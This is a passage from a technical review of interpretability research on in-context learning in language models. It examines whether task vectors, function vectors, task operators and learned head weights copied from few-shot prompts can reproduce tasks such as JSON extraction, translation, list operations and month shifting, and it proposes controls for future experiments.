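Tikhonov and colleagues studied the same problem token by token, using answers with a fixed structure. Llama 3 8B reads a description of a car and has to turn it into JSON, a text format for data with labelled fields. One description covers a red Rolls-Royce Cullinan in Sydney, including its engine, leather, mileage and price. The right answer is `{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}`. The three fields and their order never change, but the description alone doesn't indicate which details to include, so the model has to learn this from seven demonstrations.

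An ordinary transplant uses only the state of the arrow before the answer. Tikhonov and colleagues instead tried the state of every token in the last demonstration's answer. At each step of the new answer, they overwrote the current token's state at layer 15 with each of these in turn and checked whether the model's next token was right. They also recorded the model's output without any insertion. In their printed example, the demonstration is about a green car in Berlin and the new input is about a grey car in Vancouver. The table shows the main steps.

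| Next token needed | States from the demonstration that produced it | Right without insertion? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | None | No |
| `color` | Opening brace | No |
| The car's colour | Colon after `color` | No |
| `city` | Comma after the colour | No |
| Start of the city's name | Colon after `city` | Yes |
| `model` | Comma after the city | No |
| Start of the model's name | Colon after `model` | Yes |

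The state at the arrow, the usual task vector, did not even make the model open the JSON. The first state that worked as a task vector was at the brace, right before the first field name. Tikhonov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model sets up each part of a complex answer close to where that part is needed, which agrees with the results at the commas.

The three colons are the same token, but their states aren't interchangeable. With the state of the colon after `city`, the model did not give the car's colour, even though it had just written `"color":"`. But the model put the right punctuation after a field name when it received the state of any of the three field names, and also when it received no state.

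The map also shows that inserting a state can disrupt an answer. After writing "V", the model finished "Vancouver" correctly on its own, but every inserted state kept it from finishing the word. Overwriting a state mid-word probably erases information about which word the model is writing.

One example might not be representative, so they repeated the comparison on 100 pairs of few-shot prompts and new descriptions. They measured the average probability the model gave to the right token under three conditions: with nothing inserted, with one task vector inserted at the arrow, and with a separate state inserted for each step. They took these states, which they call sub-task vectors, from the corresponding tokens of a demonstration.

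| Token to predict | No insertion | One vector at the arrow | Sub-task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| `color` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| `city` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| `model` | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector changed nothing by more than 0.01, while the sub-task vectors helped at every step. The increases for the field names are weaker evidence that these vectors carry tasks. The brace is always followed by `color` in the demonstrations, so its state may simply contain "color" as the next token, and transplanting it would then copy an answer instead of a task. The increases for the values are better evidence, because the values differ from car to car. A state taken from just before "green" made the model write "grey", so it must have conveyed something like "give the colour of this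 car".

The model partly predicts the later values from the text already written. Without any insertion, it gives the right city a probability of 0.54, because the answer so far ends in `"city":"` and the description names a city. The right colour gets only 0.02, although `"color":"` is just as clear a cue. The model may need one value in the text before it can predict the form of the others, for example whether a colour starts with a capital letter.

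Six sub-task vectors are still far from replacing the demonstrations. Each probability in the table is for a single token, given the text before it. If the six steps were independent, the chance of getting all of them right would be about

$$0.81 \times 0.61 \times 0.74 \times 0.93 \times 0.42 \times 0.83 \approx 0.12$$

By the same calculation, the single vector's chance is practically zero. The weakest step is the last field name, at 0.42.

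### When is a single vector enough for a long answer?

In the same study, one vector made the same model translate a whole sentence into French. The translation has 12 words, many more than the three items in a mixed task, so length alone doesn't stop a vector from working.

The likely reason is that a text in French tends to continue in French. The vector only has to make the model begin with "Ce" instead of "The", and the words already written then keep the output in French. The same could be true of rewriting a sentence as an imperative, where "Save" is enough to determine the form of "Save water."

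An experiment by Kwon and colleagues shows how much the first token can affect a long answer. Their method uses a fitted matrix to turn the model's zero-shot state into a vector for each query. They extended it to translating English sentences into French, summarizing news articles and solving school-level maths problems step by step. They fitted the matrix on either the first token of the answer or all tokens, and inserted the vector at either the first token or all tokens. The table shows three of the four combinations for Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth did about as well as fitting and inserting at the first token. Translation and summary scores measure word overlap with a human-written reference, and the maths score is the percentage of correct answers.

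| Task | Zero-shot | Fitted and inserted at first token | Fitted and inserted at all tokens | Fitted at first token, inserted at all | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.4 | 30.5 | 29.9 | 17.2 | 35.7 |
| Summaries | 22.9 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 36.1 |
| Maths | 22.3 | 20.4 | 28.6 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

Kwon and colleagues add the vector to the final layer's state, which later tokens cannot attend to. A vector added only at the first token can therefore affect the rest of the answer only through the first token the model writes. This first-token insertion gave 29% of the demonstrations' benefit on translation and 24% on summaries, but none on maths, where each step of a solution needs a different calculation. The model improved on maths only with a matrix fitted on all tokens and a new vector at each one, which gave just 23% of the demonstrations' benefit.

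The worst combination took the matrix fitted on the first token and applied it at every token, which did worse than using no vector on all three tasks. The vector that helps at the start of an answer evidently differs from the one that helps later, so a researcher can't make a vector work for a longer answer just by repeating it. But these vectors depend on the query, so the results apply only loosely to a fixed vector.

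Repetition worked better for Todd and colleagues, who added a fixed function vector at every token in GPT-J. With the vector for capitals, a sentence about a visit to Italy continues in fluent English with Rome, the Colosseum and the Roman Forum. Translation vectors added the same way have uneven effects. The French vector sometimes makes GPT-J carry on in French, but with the Spanish vector, a sentence about "children" continues with "niños" and "en español" and then returns to English. These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how often either happens.

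### Is it the length, the change of subtask or the format?

Length alone probably reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy often falls over a series of antonyms or a rearranged list, even though the subtask never changes. Each additional output gives the model another chance to make a mistake, and any mistake becomes part of the text it reads next. If every output kept 80% of the accuracy of the one before, the third would still have 64% of the accuracy of the first. A gradual loss like this can't explain the mixed tasks, where accuracy drops almost to zero after the first output.

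The best comparison is between three antonyms in a row and an antonym followed by a capital and a translation. Both answers have three short items separated by commas, so neither length nor format can explain the difference. The mixed task also fails in a plain list without field names or braces, so the failure doesn't require a fixed format.

A fixed format may still add to the problem. The JSON task combines a long answer, a different detail for each field, and arbitrary field names that the model has to reproduce. One could isolate the effect of the field names by asking for the same details as a bare list, "red, Sydney, Cullinan". If the single vector still failed, the field names would not be the main obstacle.

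The most important factor seems to be how many choices the model can't work out from the query and what it has already written. A French sentence requires one such choice, and so do three antonyms, because the first pair reveals the rule for the others. A mixed task requires a new choice at each comma. This account fits the results, but it assumes that the model relies heavily on the text it has already written. The control with a given first answer would test that assumption.

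It leaves open why a vector doesn't include all the choices. Li and colleagues speculate that models set up only the task they need next, to save capacity. But a hidden state may have plenty of room. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) compressed written instructions, such as "Given a country, return its capital", into one vector. They trained a small network to weight each instruction token, summed the weighted hidden states from layer 12, and replaced the hidden state of a placeholder token before the query with that sum at layer 2.

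On task types the network had trained on, Llama 3.1 8B reached 85.4% accuracy with the vector, compared with 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. On new task types, it reached 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the instruction. In a preliminary test on the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B, one vector encoded nine task types at once without a clear loss of accuracy.

So a three-part task probably does not fail because the vector lacks space. But each query in that test required only one of the nine tasks and a short answer, while a mixed task requires the model to follow several instructions in the right order. Training may also have produced a vector that the model would never form from demonstrations. The trained vector was placed at a separate token in layer 2, where every later token can use it in nearly all layers, whereas a task vector inserted halfway up is available only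 in the upper half. This early placement might help with long answers, but Ardoin and colleagues tested it mainly on short ones.

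## Does a failed transplant show that no single vector exists?

A failed transplant rules out one vector at one layer and token, so it doesn't show that the task has no compact vector at any layer or token. The extraction may be to blame, since Ardoin and colleagues' trained vectors suggest that a hidden state can hold more than researchers have managed to copy out of few-shot prompts.

A transplant can fail even when a suitable vector exists. The researcher may have copied from the wrong token or layer, weakened the task signal by averaging over prompts or choosing the wrong heads, or inserted the vector too weakly or too late. If none of these is the cause, the model probably has to keep attending to the demonstrations while it processes the query, in which case no vector copied beforehand would be enough.

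### Can a model hold the task at a token where the transplant fails?

Li and colleagues trained classifiers that could identify a prompt's task from the model's state at almost any formatting token. But when they copied these states into the matching tokens of a zero-shot prompt, only the state at the last colon, just before the answer, reliably made the model do the task. The states at "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" gave almost zero accuracy on most tasks. Some of the few exceptions probably occurred because the answer began with the same word as the query.

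So a transplant can fail at a token whose state clearly differs from task to task. But the classifier's success is only weak evidence that the state could make the model perform the task. Telling 14 tasks apart takes less than four bits of information, and the classifier can use any consistent difference between the prompts, whether or not later layers respond to it.

Two follow-up tests suggest that the two kinds of information overlap. In the first, classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens could also identify the task from the last colon's state. They were always right on most tasks and right 75–81% of the time on list operations such as reversing, where guessing would give 3–6%. In the second, the state of the colon after "Q", which comes before the query, partly restored some tasks when Li and colleagues inserted it at the last colon. The same state had done almost nothing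 at its own position, so it had failed there at least partly because of where it was inserted.

### When are the insertion or the heads to blame?

The function vectors that Li and colleagues built for Gemma 3 failed even on simple tasks, so these failures can't show which tasks lack a compact vector. The group suspects that the cause is how Gemma 3 normalizes hidden states, together with the growing length of these states in later layers.

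The effect of length is easy to work out. Before a component reads a hidden state $h$, the model rescales it, so the direction of $h$ matters more than its length. Adding a vector $v$ at right angles to $h$ turns it by an angle $\varphi$, where

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If the function vector and $h$ are perpendicular and equally long, adding the vector turns $h$ by 45 degrees. If $h$ is ten times longer, it turns by less than 6 degrees, and the model may hardly respond. A task vector avoids this problem because it replaces the state with one of normal length. Multiplying the function vectors by larger and larger factors would test this explanation. Nadaf did this with his vectors, which worked well on Gemma 2 9B, but he used a different model and different vectors.

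Tests of the same task on models of the same family can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the task has a compact vector. English-to-French translation was one of the tasks that failed to transfer on Qwen3 in Li and colleagues' tests. But in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) got 44% accuracy from a task vector on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, which is 63% of the 70% accuracy they got from demonstrations. On the eight-billion-parameter version, the task vector recovered 72% of the accuracy from demonstrations. They used instruction-tuned models, different word pairs and a different prompt format, and tried every layer. In the same experiment, a function vector scored 0% on the smaller model.

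Choosing heads better can also rescue a vector, as it did in Hu and colleagues' addition task. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, tried a similar idea on 15 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. They gave each of GPT-J's 448 heads a weight and trained the weights for each task to raise the probability of the right answer on prompts with shuffled answers. The vector for layer $\ell$ is

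$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ and $\omega_{\ell j}$ is its learned weight. The weights can be negative. The table shows accuracy in percent on zero-shot prompts for seven of the tasks.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | Learned head weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.0 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
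| Synonym | 1.2 | 2.7 | 18.8 |
| Person's occupation | 0.0 | 4.3 | 36.3 |
| Antonym | 2.3 | 35.2 | 53.5 |
| English to French | 0.0 | 23.4 | 53.5 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.0 | 29.3 | 66.4 |

Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had little effect in GPT-J on four tasks, including sentiment, sports and synonyms. Learned weights improve the results on these three, but the results remain poor. With five demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-J is right about 75% of the time on sentiment and 86% on sports, so the choice of heads explains only a small part of those two failures. For occupations, though, testing only the function vector would have been badly misleading.

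Saglam and colleagues both learn head weights and insert a separate vector at every layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. In-context vectors, which add a vector at every layer without learned head weights, score 12.9% on sports and 14.2% on synonyms. Much of the improvement on these two tasks may therefore come from inserting at more layers. Because both methods insert a vector at every layer, neither tests a compact vector.

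### What does a fitted vector reveal about the model?

Saglam and colleagues hoped to approximate the weights the model gives its heads. Their training can't show that they succeeded, because it only rewards right answers, and many different sets of weights might produce the same answers. They also found no pattern in the learned weights, which all lay between −3 and 3. They had drawn the starting values from a standard normal distribution, which puts almost all values in that range.

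Still, their vectors are more informative than one trained without restriction, like Fu and colleagues', because the training could only adjust 448 weights that mix the heads' existing outputs. If such a mixture makes the model name occupations, those outputs must already have contained some of what the model needs to do so.

They also tested regression, where the model has to infer a numerical function from examples. They trained small transformers with 9.5 million weights on three kinds of function: linear functions of 20 numbers, linear functions in which only three of the 20 numbers matter, and small neural networks. Training prompts had at most 41 examples for the linear functions and 101 for the neural networks. The models' errors grew on longer prompts because they had never learned to handle the later positions.

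Saglam and colleagues tested whether a vector could restore the lost accuracy. Function vectors helped only somewhat on linear functions, even after the group adjusted the number of heads and the layers, and in-context vectors made the results worse. Vectors with learned head weights brought the error back close to its best level. Fitting them on prompts about a quarter to a third longer than those in training kept the error low at every greater length the group tested. The group concluded that the standard methods don't generalize beyond language.

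That conclusion goes too far, because the long prompts still contained all the examples. The model could no longer track positions, so a vector that only corrected for unfamiliar positions could have passed the test without carrying the function. A transplant into a prompt with a single new input, like the one Yang, Lin and colleagues ran, would show whether the vector carries the function. Saglam and colleagues left task vectors out of the regression tests because the prompts have no separator such as an arrow, but Yang, Lin and colleagues' task vectors formed only without a separator.

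Saglam and colleagues found that their vectors made the distribution of the model's final hidden states more like its distribution on prompts of a familiar length. They think the vectors work mainly by dominating the final state. A vector that does this may therefore produce the right output by a different route from the one the model normally takes.

### What do richer objects than one vector recover?

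If the task is spread over many places, copying more of them should help. Xiong and colleagues did this with what they call a task operator. It starts from an exact equation for the output $u$ of one attention head at one token after the demonstrations:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the demonstrations, $b$ is what it adds from them, and $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the prompt. The equation holds because a head's attention weights sum to one. If a head puts 70% of its attention on the demonstrations, then $w = 0.3$, and what it reads from the query counts 30% as much as it would without them.

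They recorded $w$ and $b$ for every head in every layer and averaged them over 32 prompts with eight demonstrations each. Each formatting token has its own values, while all the query's tokens share one set and all the answer's tokens share another. On a zero-shot prompt, they multiplied each head's current output by $w$ and added $b$, so the result depends on the query even though $w$ and $b$ are fixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shifts $b$ for one token contain 32 × 4,096 numbers, 32 times as many as a function vector.

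The table gives accuracy on this model in percent.

| Task | Zero-shot | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 1.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Singular to plural | 10.9 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Capitalize a list of letters | 0.0 | 88.3 | 50.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a list of letters | 0.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 51.6 | 48.4 |
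| Remove repeated letters | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 37.5 |
| School-level maths problems | 37.9 | 41.3 | 41.7 | 75.8 | 80.1 |

The operator adds most on maths and on the two list tasks that single vectors can't do. The lists have 5 to 12 letters, and the model has to write out the whole result. Part of the gain on maths may come from format, though. The scoring uses the number after the phrase "The answer is" and cuts off solutions at 512 tokens. The demonstrations include that phrase and keep solutions short, so a model could score higher without reasoning any better.

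Xiong and colleagues then applied the operator to only some of the tokens, using the smaller Qwen3 model.

| Tokens that receive the operator | English to French | Reverse a list | Remove repeated letters | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting tokens only | 67.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 79.6 |
| Formatting and query | 66.4 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 77.3 |
| Formatting and answer | 67.2 | 8.6 | 10.9 | 85.4 |
| All three | 67.2 | 39.1 | 17.2 | 86.2 |

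Translation needs changes only at the formatting tokens, which include the last token before the answer, where researchers usually insert a vector. Reversing a list needs changes at the query's tokens and the answer's tokens. This fits the guess that a vector at the last token can't make up for the model having read the list words without knowing the task. However, nobody has tried the operator on counting.

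Single vectors don't always fail on these lists, however. On the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3, an ordinary function vector removed repeated letters correctly 57% of the time, compared with 77% for demonstrations. The vector averaged 56% over ten different draws of demonstrations, so the result wasn't due to a lucky prompt.

Xiong and colleagues also argue that adding a fixed shift isn't enough, because accuracy fell to zero on all five language and list tasks when they used only $w$ or only $b$ at the formatting tokens. This doesn't rule out a single well-placed shift, since their test added shifts to every head in every layer at once without reducing what the heads already produce. The ordinary function vector is also a fixed shift, and on the same model it capitalized 95% of the lists correctly.

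Their data also help to judge whether averaging blurs the task. At 92% of the combinations of layer, head and token, the shifts from different prompts pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, so averaging loses little for most heads. But on removing repeated letters, using 32 prompts instead of 8 raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 20% to 28%, while the similarity hardly changed. A few combinations probably matter far more than the rest, and the average similarity across all of them reveals little about those few. When only the most important 1% of combinations were kept, the operator failed on almost every list task, while keeping 20% was nearly enough for capitalizing and reversing.

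*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a single place in the model, the last token's state at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, for a small set of directions that matter. The experiment used 34 factual relations, such as a country's capital, and prompts with 12 demonstrations. Shuffling the answers lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%, and copying the whole state from the intact prompt restored it to 65.5%. Copying only 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions restored it to 60.5%, which is 79% of the gap, while copying the other 4,023 did not raise accuracy.

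In a second task, the demonstrations translated English words into either French or Spanish, and nothing else in the prompt indicated the language. Here 92 dimensions restored 41% of the gap, and the full state restored 72%. Choosing a language may rely more on other layers or tokens, or the method may have missed some relevant directions.

### Does a successful transplant show that the model uses the vector?

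Tang and colleagues' results on factual relations may be weak evidence for a compact representation of the task, because their transplant may have copied the answer. They took the state from an intact prompt that ended in the same query, and they chose the 73 dimensions by how strongly they covaried with the output vector for the right answer's first token. In layer 30 of a 32-layer model, the state of the last token after "France" may already contain "Paris".

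The layers at which copying worked also suggest that the copied state contains answers. Copying the whole state had almost no effect up to layer 14 and became effective only after about layer 21, whereas task vectors usually work best near the middle layers and function vectors do little in the last ones. Copying a random set of 73 dimensions, or a set from an unrelated task, had almost no effect, but we should also expect this if the chosen dimensions contain answers. Tang and colleagues found that the chosen dimensions separate relations well across three prompt wordings. This suggests that the dimensions contain some information about the relation, though answers to the same relation also resemble each other. Using a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would remove this doubt.

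A vector can also trigger a task without being the one that the model forms from demonstrations, as the summed vectors that beat the extracted ones suggest. And a vector can raise accuracy while triggering a different task, as happened in a 2026 experiment on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The task was to shift a month by $k$, so for $k = 3$ the answer to "February" is "May". The researchers built a function vector for each of the 12 shifts from prompts that had the same number of demonstrations but varied in which months appeared.

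All the vectors passed three common checks. First, the model could do the task from the demonstrations. Second, vectors from two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Third, inserting a vector raised accuracy, and even the worst set of vectors raised it from 0.08 to 0.26.

But many of the vectors ignored $k$ and made the model name a month next to the one in the query. The margin used to measure this is the share of right answers minus the share of neighbouring months, leaving out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the two are hard to tell apart. It is +1 if the vector always does the intended task and −1 if it always produces a neighbour.

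| Months in the demonstrations | Different months per prompt | Accuracy with demonstrations, hardest shift | Margin with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| 9 months | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

In the last row, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months, split about evenly between the previous month and the next. This explains the rise in average accuracy. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is right only for a shift of 0 and scores 1/12, or 0.08. A set of vectors that was right only for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 would score 3/12, or 0.25.

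Prompts with fewer different months did better on the checks, as they were easier for the model and gave slightly more stable vectors. The model had learned $k$ from these prompts, since it also shifted months that weren't among the demonstrations. But the vector didn't contain $k$ in a usable form, and none of 672 combinations of layer and strength produced a positive margin.

The reason might be the same as in Hu and colleagues' addition task, where most of the selected heads only signalled that the answer should be a number. The 12 shift vectors shared one large component, which made up 80–95% of them, and $k$ was only a small correction to it. Making the vector stronger amplifies both parts equally. These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and vectors made with Hendel and colleagues' method had no effect for the middle shifts. Nobody knows yet how common such impostors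 are.

### Which controls would separate absence from poor extraction?

Researchers should run the same procedure on an easy task, such as naming capitals, in the same model. If that fails too, as it does with function vectors on Gemma 3, we can't conclude anything about counting from a failure on counting. The sweep should also include the vector's strength and the token where it is inserted. For a task that involves a number, such as shifting months, researchers should report accuracy for each shift and how often the model gives the answer to the most likely wrong task.

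A stronger test is to train a vector directly. Researchers could freeze the model, choose a layer and token, and adjust the vector until the model answers zero-shot queries as well as possible, then test it on new queries. They could also train several vectors at once, placed at the query's tokens as well as the last one, and compare the results.

| Extracted vector | One trained vector | Several trained vectors | Likely explanation |
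|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | Works | One vector can trigger the task, but the extraction missed it or the model doesn't form it there |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The task needs changes in more than one place |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The model may need the demonstrations themselves |

Success with a trained vector should be interpreted carefully, because training can give the model help that its own demonstrations never would, as it did with Fu and colleagues' spatial relations. Researchers could therefore also train the vector under Saglam and colleagues' restriction, as a mixture of the heads' average outputs, but insert it at only one layer. For tasks with a parameter, they could follow Hu and colleagues and check that the same mixture works for values left out of training. Failure isn't conclusive either, because training can get stuck, so researchers should start it from several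 different vectors, including the extracted one.

If every transplant fails, researchers can test whether the model keeps reading the demonstrations by blocking attention to them from a chosen layer upwards. If accuracy holds up, then by that layer the states of the query and the tokens after it contain everything the model needs, and copying enough of those states should restore the task. If accuracy collapses wherever the block begins, the upper layers depend on the demonstrations directly. On counting, researchers should block attention from the list words and from the last colon separately, because the model may mark each fruit as it reads the list and add up the marks only at the colon.
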